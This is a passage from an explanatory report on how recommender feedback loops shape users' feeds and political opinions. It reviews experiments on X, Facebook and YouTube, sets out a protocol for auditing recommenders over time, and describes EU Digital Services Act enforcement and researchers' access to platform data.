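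Before the experiment, 76% of these people had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. The experiment therefore measures the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759.

Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would take someone in the middle of the sample past about 5% of the others. Switching the algorithm off had an estimated effect of 0.02 in the same direction, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The switching-off test had three times as many people as the switching-on test, so a small sample can't explain the null result. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04,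 so the data rule out a full reversal of −0.12, and even half of one.

The group averages for three of the outcomes show the pattern:

| Outcome at the end (%) | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
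| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

People who had used the algorithm for seven weeks gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along, and only those who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so the shift is a difference between randomly formed groups, not a recorded change in anyone's answers.

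Neither switch measurably changed partisanship or affective polarisation, meaning how much the two sides dislike each other. But the algorithm may have widened the gap between their opinions on issues. When Gauthier and colleagues divided the sample by party, the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample is too small to test this reliably.

The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% in chronological feeds to 9.3% in algorithmic ones) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%), so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference between the parties. X may have shown Democrats some of the extra posts because its ranking can treat angry replies as a sign of interest. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on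 research in which this problem affected left-leaning users most.

### The follow list as the loop's memory

To see what the algorithm was promoting, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model, Llama 3, then labelled the posts. The average shares, in percent, were as follows:

| Type of post or account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
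|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal posts | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| News organisations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

The algorithm more than halved the share of posts by news organisations and showed more from activists on both sides. It raised the share of conservative posts by only two or three percentage points, which by itself seems too little to explain a shift in opinion.

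The proposed explanation is that people began to follow some of the accounts they were seeing. The researchers checked whom 2,387 consenting participants followed. Those who had switched the algorithm on followed a larger number of conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, but the number of liberal accounts they followed was no higher. Those who had switched it off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

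This makes a feedback loop with a memory. A simple model, which is not in the paper, shows how it works. Let $e_t$ be the share of conservative posts in someone's feed in week $t$, and $F_t$ the share among posts by accounts they follow. Let $z_t$ be 1 when the algorithm is on and 0 when it is off. Then

$$e_t = F_t + R\,z_t$$

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + k\,z_t - d\,(F_t - F_0)$$

$R$ is what the ranking adds directly, and $k$ is what a week of new follows adds. $F_0$ is the share before the algorithm was turned on, and $d$ is the fraction of the added share that disappears each week as people unfollow accounts or the accounts stop posting.

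Suppose $F_0$ is 15%, $R$ is 3 points, $k$ is 1.3 points a week and $d$ is zero because nobody unfollows anyone. After seven weeks, the followed accounts supply 24% and the ranking brings the total to 27%. Switching the algorithm off removes only the ranking's 3 points, so the feed stays at 24% for good. If people instead dropped a tenth of the remaining added share each week, about half of the 9 points gained from followed accounts would be gone within seven weeks.

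The evidence for this mechanism comes from chronological feeds, which the extension captured even for people who were using the algorithm. A chronological feed contains only posts by followed accounts, so any difference between groups must come from whom people follow. After the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in these feeds was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher among people assigned to switch the algorithm on than among those assigned to stay chronological. The share by conservative activists was 6.1 points (28%) higher. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

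The follows therefore seem to have changed people's feeds about three times as much as the ranking did directly. This may be because a chronological feed includes everything a followed account posts, so a few prolific activists can fill a lot of it. But the 9-point estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison involves only about 70 people per group. Gauthier and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

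On YouTube, the record of past behavior that fed the loop was the stored watch history. On X, part of that record is a list that users build themselves, which still affects what they see when the recommender is off.

### Other reasons why switching off might do nothing

The experiment's evidence of persistence comes from comparing people who had chosen different feeds before it began, not from switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The two groups could differ in how they respond. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the results, but reweighting can't adjust for unmeasured traits. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who want more control over what they see might both choose a chronological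 feed and react differently to an algorithmic one.

Opinions could also persist even if the accounts a person follows don't reinforce them. Someone who has come to see the Trump investigations as a political attack may still think so after the posts stop.

The effect may also wear off during exposure. The algorithm could shift opinions for a few months before people get used to it and drift back. Switching it off would then do nothing for long-standing users, because there would be no effect left to reverse. The group averages are evidence against this, although they also compare people who chose different feeds. If the effect had worn off, long-standing users should have opinions like those of people who stayed on the chronological feed, but their opinions are closer to those of people who newly switched to the algorithmic feed.

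A further experiment could separate these explanations. Volunteers on the chronological feed would switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, then off for seven more. When they switch it off, the researchers would remove all newly followed accounts from the follow lists of a randomly chosen half. If the follow list keeps opinions in place, opinions should drift back in that half but not in the other. If they drift back in neither half, they persist without the follow list. If they drift back in both, the original asymmetry probably came from differences between the people who had chosen each feed. The experiment would need at least 1,200 volunteers, since the switching-on test, with about that many, was only just precise enough to detect an effect of 0.12.

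Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) mostly praised the experiment's rigour but also noted its limits. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán said it doesn't show whether the effect grows or fades over longer periods, or how the algorithm affects someone new to X. The effect on newcomers matters because most people start with the algorithmic feed, whereas everyone in the switching-on test had opted out of it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, attributed the conservative direction of the shift to what was attracting engagement on X at the time. If he is right, the same kind of ranking could push opinions leftwards in another country or year.

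### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Before this experiment, the main evidence on the question was negative. During the 2020 American election, Meta gave dozens of outside academics access to its data and cooperated on experiments that changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people, according to AllSides' *Tweaking Facebook feeds is no easy fix for polarization, studies find* (2023). One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or other political attitudes.

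Gauthier and colleagues argue that a feedback loop would produce this null result if its effects lasted after the algorithm was switched off. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it, as did the half of the X experiment that also found no effect. The Meta experiment therefore can't show how the algorithm affected those people when they first encountered it.

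The argument works less well for the other experiments in the Meta series. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reduced the number of reshared posts, another that removed political advertisements, and a third that moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. All three found null effects on political attitudes. The experiment with like-minded sources is the hardest to explain by the follow list. If followed accounts sustain people's opinions, showing people less from the like-minded ones should have weakened those opinions at least a little. Perhaps the opinions no longer depended on the posts, or like-minded sources on Facebook had never had much influence.

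Experiments that take people off a platform fit the memory explanation better, because they cut off the followed accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and another in which leaving it in 2020 reduced self-reported votes for Trump, though not by enough to pass the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends there and gain free time, so losing the accounts they followed is only one of many changes.

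### Half a video's difference

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a much shorter version of the loop. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In four experiments with 8,883 participants in total, they changed the recommendations and measured the effect on what people watched and thought.

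In the first three experiments, each person got a starting video and then chose what to watch next from a list of four. The balanced recommender offered two videos from each side of the issue, while the slanted one offered three from the same side as the video the person had just watched. After five videos, which took 15 to 30 minutes, participants answered the survey again. The fourth experiment assigned people to fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or didn't.

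The slanted lists changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their opinions, their feelings about opponents or their trust in the media. Yu and colleagues likewise found no measurable attitude change in their four-week trial on the real YouTube. The starting video did affect people with moderate views, so the videos could persuade.

Liu and colleagues describe their changes to the recommendations as heavy-handed and argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say algorithms polarise people. But for someone who picks at random, the slanted lists add only about half a video from the first video's side. With the balanced lists, two of the four videos after the first will come from that side on average. With the slanted lists, the chance of picking a video from that side is 75% at the first choice, then falls to 63%, 56% and 53% because the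 slant follows whichever video came last. These chances add up to an average of about 2.5 videos. The gap is still about half a video for someone who is twice as likely to pick any given video from the first side as one from the other. Someone who always picks their own side could do so with either recommender.

The experiment tests whether watching about half a video more from one side, during half an hour on an unfamiliar site, changes people's opinions. The null result counts against the more dramatic claims about YouTube, in which a single session greatly changes a viewer's opinions. It has little bearing on the process that Gauthier and colleagues propose, because participants couldn't follow accounts on the site and didn't return the next day. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects, or effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

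### Moving hostile posts instead of changing the slant

The Meta experiments, Liu and colleagues' experiments and the feed switch on X did not change how people felt about their political opponents, but a further experiment on X did. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, describes a browser extension that rearranged the algorithmic feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts that had at least four of them.

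The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5% political. For the first three days, the extension monitored feeds without changing them. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated them 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. People also reported changes in anger and sadness when surveyed inside the feed, but these had disappeared by the final survey.

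The two effects are about the same size, although the first treatment changed the feed much more than the second. Hostile posts initially made up 10.6% of an average feed. The first treatment removed 91% of them, or nearly ten posts per hundred. The second increased them by 23%, or two to three posts per hundred. Taken literally, the estimates imply that adding a hostile post had four or five times the effect of removing one. A more cautious reading is that the estimates are too rough to compare, since the confidence intervals run from almost nothing to more than four degrees.

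To reconcile this with the earlier null results, Quattrociocchi argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that experiments that only change the ideological mix of a feed often do little to people's feelings, while those that target animosity have a measurable effect. This fits the two experiments on X, where switching to the algorithmic feed brought more conservative posts and changed opinions on issues, while moving hostile posts changed feelings about opponents. The explanation would be more convincing if the published feed data from 2023 included a measure of hostility. Activists may well be more hostile than the news organisations they replaced, and if so, the switch should have affected feelings too.

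Stray and colleagues then tested five alternative rankings over a longer period. From September 2024, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. For one group it moved constructive posts up, and for another it also moved toxic posts down. For three other groups it added, respectively, posts that go against political stereotypes, posts likely to appeal to both parties, and news from reliable outlets. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

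On average across the five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The rankings that added news and that moved toxic posts down had the clearest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. Support for political violence, empathy with opponents and knowledge of the news did not change.

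This result is fragile. The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005, but they report this one only as below 0.05. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, though those who dropped out did not differ significantly from the rest. On the other hand, all five rankings pointed in the same direction. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which may have diluted the effect.

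### What persistence, time and measurement can explain

The null result for affective polarisation on X could be consistent with these findings if the effects on feelings are real but very small. Switching the algorithm on had an estimated effect of −0.004 standard deviations on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. The published p-value implies a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04, so an effect as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found would fit inside it. The combined measure also includes party identification, which rarely changes within weeks, while Piccardi and colleagues asked only about warmth towards the other side.

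Length of exposure explains less of the difference in results. People's feelings changed when researchers moved hostile posts for seven days, but not when people spent seven weeks on a different feed. If a reinforcing loop were compounding the effect, the longer experiment by Stray and colleagues should have found a much larger effect than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. Its participants had used the new rankings for between three and four and a half months by the last survey, but the effect was no larger. The comparison is rough because the rankings, platforms and measures differed. Still, it suggests that the effect levels off early.

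Whether these changes in feeling reverse is unknown. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment, and Stray and colleagues surveyed them while the extension was still running. Both point out that a platform could leave a new ranking on indefinitely, but that doesn't tell us whether the effect would last after the ranking was turned off. If the effect of a week of calmer posts fades in a few days, it doesn't last the way the effect of following accounts on X seems to.

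Stray and colleagues mention one experiment that deliberately changed whom people followed. Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, and the gap between their ratings of the two parties shrank by about one degree. This supports the idea that whom people follow affects how they feel. It also makes it a little more puzzling that the X experiment found no effect on affective polarisation, because the people who switched the algorithm on did change whom they followed. Perhaps following outlets from the other side affects people differently from following activists on their own side. Piccardi and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which seeing opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

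The platform is the hardest difference to assess. Nobody seems to have repeated the switching-on experiment on X or elsewhere, and it would be difficult on a platform where nearly everyone has used the algorithm from the start. X has also rebuilt its recommender since 2023. The closest follow-up is *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which simulates a chronological feed instead of testing one on people. It estimates the effect on engagement, not opinions, and that effect changes sign from month to month, with the chronological feed increasing engagement in about a third of months. If reactions to a feed depend that much on the month, an experiment from a single summer is weak evidence about other periods.

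Real experiments also differ in their estimates of engagement. An early version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper reported no significant change, while The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* says that people with calmer feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings reduced daily time on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute and increased it on X by about a third of a minute.

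Like audits of single accounts, all of these experiments miss any effect the recommender has on everyone at once. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to all users. If an algorithm rewards angry posts and politicians respond by writing more of them, people with chronological feeds who follow those politicians will see the angrier posts too. Comparing the two feeds would then cancel out that part of the effect, even if it were the largest part. Stray and colleagues expect that rewarding constructive posts for everyone on a platform would likewise give people a reason to write more of them, so the effect on polarisation could be larger than in their experiment.

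## How to audit a recommender over time

An auditor who looks at a recommender once can see what is on people's pages, but not whether their clicks put it there. On the site described earlier, which fills half of each page according to the reader's clicks and half from a fixed mix, sport levels off at about 37% of a reader's page. Suppose an editor at another site gives every reader 37% sport and never looks at the click figures. An auditor who visits both sites once will find the same share of sport. Visiting daily for a month won't help the auditor tell them apart either, because the loop on the first site has already settled.

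The difference appears only when someone's behaviour changes. If the reader starts clicking at random, sport falls to 29%, 24% and then 22% of her next three pages, while on the editor's site it stays at 37%.

Repeated visits are more useful while a feedback loop is still changing the recommendations, but they can't identify the cause of a change. For example, sport recommendations could also increase because the World Cup has started. Snapshots can even mislead about the direction of change. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, people who relied more on recommendations often looked more diverse at the end, although everyone's diversity had fallen during the simulation. An audit therefore has to follow the same accounts over time and, where possible, change what they click or see.

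### Five designs

Auditors have five main designs to choose from:

| Design | What it records | What it can randomise | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | How clicks change exposure | Histories, clicks, profile details | Unrealistic scripts, no real tastes |
| Browser extensions and data donation | Real people's exposure and clicks | Nothing, unless combined with an experiment | Dropout, missing phone use, incomplete files |
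| User experiments without the platform's help | How exposure changes clicks and attitudes, and sometimes how clicks change exposure | What volunteers see, which feed they use, what enters their histories | Dropout, small samples, no control over other users |
| Platform-run experiments | Both steps, for very many users | Ranking rules, training data | Shared training data, dependence on the company |
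| Logs supplied by the platform | Both steps, over long periods | Nothing after the fact | Unlogged exposure, no record of software changes |

Sock puppets can test only the exposure step, because a script makes their clicks. Small details of that script can affect the results. Pecher and colleagues trained their TikTok accounts on 25 videos in a day, waited another day for the system to respond, and then ran each account for about an hour a day. The accounts skipped unwanted videos after one or two seconds. TikTok might have flagged an instant skip as automated or treated a longer view as interest.

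*Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes an audit of YouTube from inside Kyrgyzstan that used each sock puppet only once, so that nothing an account did in one run could affect the next. This is a sensible way to find out what YouTube recommends to an account with a given short history, but it doesn't work for studying the feedback loop, which requires measuring the carry-over from one session to the next.

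*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes separating an account's attributes from its behaviour, so that auditors can change one and hold the other fixed. Tan and colleagues would have needed to do this to separate gender from hobbies. AI agents might also browse more naturally than a fixed script. However, an agent's choices reflect its language model's tendencies, so an auditor would have to use the same model version throughout. Otherwise, a change in the agent could look like a change in the recommender.

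Browser extensions record what real people see and click, including the items they pass over. Data donation, in which people use their legal right to a copy of their personal data and give that copy to researchers, costs less. But Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, reports that TikTok's files list links and times but don't include the videos, so nobody can tell what a person watched once the link expires.

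Dropout is a problem for long studies because the feedback loop may cause it. Suppose that 100 people start with ten topics each in their feeds. For half of them, the number falls to four, and for the others it stays at ten, so the true average falls to seven. If half of the people with narrow feeds get bored and leave, the average among those who remain is eight, and the study underestimates the narrowing by a third.

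Researchers can add an experiment by changing volunteers' feeds or histories, but a browser extension that reorders a feed may distort the feedback loop being studied. Suppose the platform ranks a post first, the extension moves it to fiftieth, and the user never scrolls that far. If the platform's records still place the post first, the missing click looks like a rejection, and the platform may show the user fewer such posts. Researchers can check for this by recording both the order the platform sends and the order on the screen throughout the experiment.

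Only the platform can change the ranking rule for large groups of similar users, or give each group its own training data. Its experiments are therefore the best way to measure other people's influence and the effects of retraining, as long as one group's data doesn't affect another group's recommendations. But the platform also decides which questions to test, how long to run each test and often whether to disclose the results.

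Logs avoid the problems of artificial accounts and volunteers, but outsiders rarely get complete logs. Many platforms offer researchers an API, which lets their software request data. Stravato Emes cites findings that these APIs omit about half of the content users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Delays make such gaps worse. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares feeds recorded by artificial accounts with what researchers could retrieve later. The TikTok recordings ended in November 2024 and the requests began the following March, so some of the missing videos may have been deleted in between.

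Unannounced software changes can undermine any of these designs. Suppose political videos rise from 10% to 16% of recommendations for accounts trained on politics over a month, and the platform changes its ranking halfway through. If they rise from 10% to 14% for untrained accounts run at the same time, the auditor can attribute only two of the six percentage points to the training. Without the untrained accounts, the auditor would attribute all six points to the training.

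### What people want, see and click

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses a news app's logs to compare three things that auditors often treat as interchangeable: what people say they want, what the system recommends and what people click. Park calls this a Preference-Exposure-Consumption audit. The logs cover January to June 2026 and contain 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

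Users' stated interests often included the news category they clicked most, but did not closely match the mix of news they read. The most-clicked category was among the stated interests for 77% of users. When Park shuffled the stated interests among users, the figure was still 62%, presumably because many people like the same categories. The overlap between users' stated interests and their three most-clicked categories was only 0.23 on the Jaccard measure, where 1 is a perfect match.

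The recommendation lists accounted for even less of what people read. For 11,440 of the clicks, the app had saved a recommendation list from the same day, and the clicked article was on that list 11.3% of the time. If each list had been drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day, the figure would have been 9.1%. Users reached most articles in other ways, and headline sections alone accounted for 65% of clicks. An auditor who treated the saved list as everything a person saw would miss most of the pages where people chose what to read.

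Users' clicks initially appeared much less diverse than their recommendations. The largest category made up 37% of recommended items and 69% of clicks. Park also compared the two using *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when all items fall in one category and 1 when they are spread evenly over the categories present. The average difference in entropy between a user's recommendations and clicks was 0.29.

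Much of this gap came from comparing small numbers with large ones. Someone who clicks three articles can't cover more than three categories, however varied her tastes, while her recommendations may include a hundred articles. Park corrected for this by repeatedly drawing random samples from each user's recommendations, each the same size as the user's number of clicks. Among people with at least five clicks, the entropy gap was then only 0.03, and among those with at least ten, it was 0.01. (Leaving out people with very few clicks probably accounts for part of the drop.)

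A gap in concentration remained. Park measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squared share of each category:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_k p_k^2$$

Among the 251 users with enough data, the HHI was 0.082 higher for clicks than for equally large samples of recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.101). This remaining gap is about as large as the difference between the HHI for clicks spread evenly over three categories (0.33) and over four (0.25).

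The two measures may disagree because of how Park normalised entropy. If a reader splits ten clicks evenly between politics and sport, the normalised entropy of her clicks is 1. A sample of ten recommendations spread evenly over five categories also scores 1, so the entropy gap is zero even though she read two categories and the app recommended five. The HHI is 0.5 for her clicks and 0.2 for the sample. The HHI is better for comparing breadth, so the vanishing entropy gap is not good evidence that people clicked as broadly as the app recommended.

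The HHI gap also doesn't show that readers narrowed their own choices. If the headline section is mostly politics, someone who picks from it at random will click mostly on politics, even if her personal recommendations are varied. Park is right not to assign responsibility to either the algorithm or the user, because the data omit most of what people saw.

The three layers correspond to parts of the loop. Stated preferences are a partial guide to tastes ($\tau_i$), recommendation lists are a partial guide to exposure ($e_{i,t}$), and clicks are $c_{i,t}$. If an auditor uses clicks to measure what people want, a loop that narrows their clicks will seem to be giving them what they want. If the auditor uses recommendations to measure what people read, the audit can miss narrowing, because people can read very narrowly from a varied list. An audit therefore has to measure all three layers separately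 and repeatedly. Park's logs contain only each user's current profile, so they can't show whether people's stated interests changed to match what they had been clicking.

Park's audit also doesn't test for a feedback loop, but its data might allow a first attempt. An auditor would check whether a user's clicks from January to March predict the categories on her lists from April to June, after controlling for her earlier lists. Even then, lasting tastes could explain a positive result, because nobody assigned the clicks at random.

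### A protocol for auditing the loop

Since no single design covers the whole loop, an audit could use scripted accounts to measure how clicks change exposure and volunteers to measure how exposure changes clicks. The auditor would need to sort items into the same categories in both parts. A workable protocol has seven steps:

1. Log every item on the page, with its time, its position and the part of the site where it appeared. The times establish whether exposure came before the click, which Park's logs could not do within a single day. The positions make it possible to correct for position bias, and logging unclicked items keeps the auditor from confusing items that people ignored with items that the system never showed.
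2. Form communities during an initial period and then keep them fixed. This avoids grouping accounts by the same exposures that the analysis later tries to predict. When comparing an account's clicks with its community's, use equal numbers of clicks so that averaging doesn't favour the community.
3. Include each account's earlier exposure in the analysis. Otherwise, a page that merely stays the same can look like an effect of clicks.
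4. Run control and placebo accounts at the same times as the others. Controls follow the usual script, so they reveal the effects of news events and software changes. Placebo accounts make as many extra clicks as the treated accounts but spread them over their usual topics, which shows whether extra activity alone changes the page.
5. Randomise some clicks, both for individual accounts and for other members of their communities. This prevents shared tastes from being mistaken for influence.
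6. Start different groups of accounts in different weeks, and keep them running across several model updates. This guards against mistaking a peculiarity of one version for a lasting property of the system, and gives the slow loop time to operate.
7. Keep recording after the altered clicks stop, and delete the added history or follows for a randomly chosen half of the accounts. This shows whether the effect lasts, and whether stored records sustain it.

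Once clicks are randomised, a fairly simple equation can describe the result:

$$e_{i,t+1} = \rho\,e_{i,t} + \beta\,z_{i,t} + \gamma\,\overline{z}_{-i,t} + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $e_{i,t}$ is the share of a chosen topic on account $i$'s page on day $t$, and $z_{i,t}$ is 1 if the auditor has assigned the account extra clicks on that topic and 0 if not. The share of other accounts in its community assigned extra clicks is $\overline{z}_{-i,t}$. The effect of the account's own clicks is $\beta$, and the effect of its community's clicks is $\gamma$. The term $\lambda_t$ is the effect of anything that affects all accounts on a given day, $\rho$ is how much of today's page carries over to tomorrow, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation.

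The carry-over explains why the length of an audit matters so much. Suppose that a day of extra clicks raises the topic's share by half a point ($\beta=0.5$) and that 90% of any change carries over ($\rho=0.9$). If the extra clicks continue, the total effect after $t$ days is

$$\beta\,\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}$$

The effect is 0.5 points after one day, 2.6 after a week and 4.8 after 30 days, and it approaches a limit of 5. An audit that stopped after a day would measure a tenth of the eventual effect. Running the experiment for the full month is safer than calculating the long-run effect from a short audit, because lasting differences between accounts can make $\rho$ look larger than it is.

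Even with this protocol, auditors would need spare accounts in every group, because accounts that run for months are more likely to be blocked. They would also have to limit artificial clicks to avoid distorting other people's recommendations, and with so few clicks, small community effects are hard to detect. Without data from the platform, auditors may not know when it updated its model, and would have to look for sudden changes among the control accounts.

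### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators and researchers some access to this kind of evidence. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission enforces these rules, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services they cover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company that breaks them can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

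Four of the duties directly affect recommenders. Companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including those their algorithms create (Articles 34 and 35). They must pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37) and offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user (Article 38). They must also give researchers access to data (Article 40).

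The risk-assessment duty has led to the enforcement case most directly about the feedback loop. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which interacting with one type of content leads to more recommendations of the same type. The Commission said this can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Officials quoted in Martin (2026), *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. The finding is not final, and TikTok can still respond.

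Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok covered the problem in its 2025 risk assessment. TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure can harm people even when every video complies with its rules. But it gave one overall rating to a category that also included extended use and social comparison, and said little about how often similar videos followed an initial viewing or whether they became more extreme. TikTok's main safeguard is a "dispersion" model that breaks up runs of similar videos, but the company doesn't specify in the assessment how much repetition the model allows.

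TikTok's evidence also didn't measure the risk. To support its rating of the risk remaining after its safeguards, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by whether they changed what those people saw.

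The Commission also found, in a final decision quoted by datalawgy in *DSA tracker #10*, that the shopping site AliExpress had inadequately assessed how its recommender and advertising systems spread illegal products, and that its assessment lacked quantitative metrics. The fine was €550 million, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In July 2026, the Commission accused Instagram and Facebook of breaking the law with addictive design, including personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). None of these cases relied on a published measurement of how a user's clicks change exposure over months.

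### Yearly audits and feeds without profiling

The independent audits mainly check whether a company has met its legal obligations. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a Compact article by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, counts auditors' opinions on individual obligations. Between the first and second audit years, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% of the total, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Companies may have complied better, but these figures aren't evidence that their recommenders became safer. Scott and Jahangir similarly caution that the 2026 assessments and audits do not establish whether users are safe.

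Software changes also make a recommender harder to audit over time. Stravato Emes cites an analysis of TikTok's compliance audit, which found that the auditors couldn't verify whether TikTok had modified its systems during the audit period. Auditors might therefore unknowingly combine evidence from several versions of a recommender in one annual audit. To study effects that build up, they would at least need a dated list of changes and enough saved exposure data to compare the periods before and after each one.

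The duty to offer a feed without profiling is more promising, partly because it gives researchers a ready-made comparison. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X relied on being able to switch people between two feeds. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, covered the non-profiled option in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, issued in September 2026. The board advises companies to present the options equally, not nudge users towards the profiled feed, and stop collecting and processing data for profiling while the other feed is on.

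Courts may further define what counts as a real choice. In *Two Stories of DSA Data (Non)-Access from an NGO perspective*, Matteo Fabbri describes a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta about the controls Meta gives users over its recommenders. He considers it an important early example of private enforcement and expects it may influence how other large platforms have to design their controls.

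Even when users can really turn personalisation off, doing so breaks only part of the loop. Without profiling, a person's own clicks should no longer shape what they see, but the feed could still rank posts by their popularity with everyone else. In a feed of followed accounts, the follow list can preserve some of the recommender's earlier influence, as seems to have happened on X. If the company keeps a user's old profile, turning personalisation back on could also restart the loop where it left off.

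### Getting the data

Article 40 offers researchers two routes to data, as *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. Its publisher, Coimisiún na Meán, is the media regulator in Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU headquarters. Researchers can apply directly to a platform for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For restricted data, a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers" and then make the request on their behalf. Records of what individual users were shown are not public, so an audit of the loop would normally need the second route.

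In 2025, the Commission adopted a legal act setting out how this route works. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) explains that the act defines who qualifies as a researcher, how researchers make requests and how platforms must respond, but warns that the vetting process is complex and slow.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first requests. Their team wanted to study paid political content on TikTok after the 2024 Romanian presidential election, and applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because it failed five of seven criteria. One of the failed criteria was proof that they were eligible researchers. Both work full-time at universities, but the team had submitted documents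 in a language not among the regulator's official languages.

Another reason for the refusal, and one that matters more for loop audits, was that the team hadn't sufficiently justified the data and periods it requested. A loop audit needs records from before, during and after a change, often over many months, and researchers may not know in advance when the platform updated its model. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Great Data Standoff* that researchers also have to request specific data without knowing what the platform holds. A company could help by publishing a description of its exposure logs, including which parts of the site they cover and how long it keeps them.

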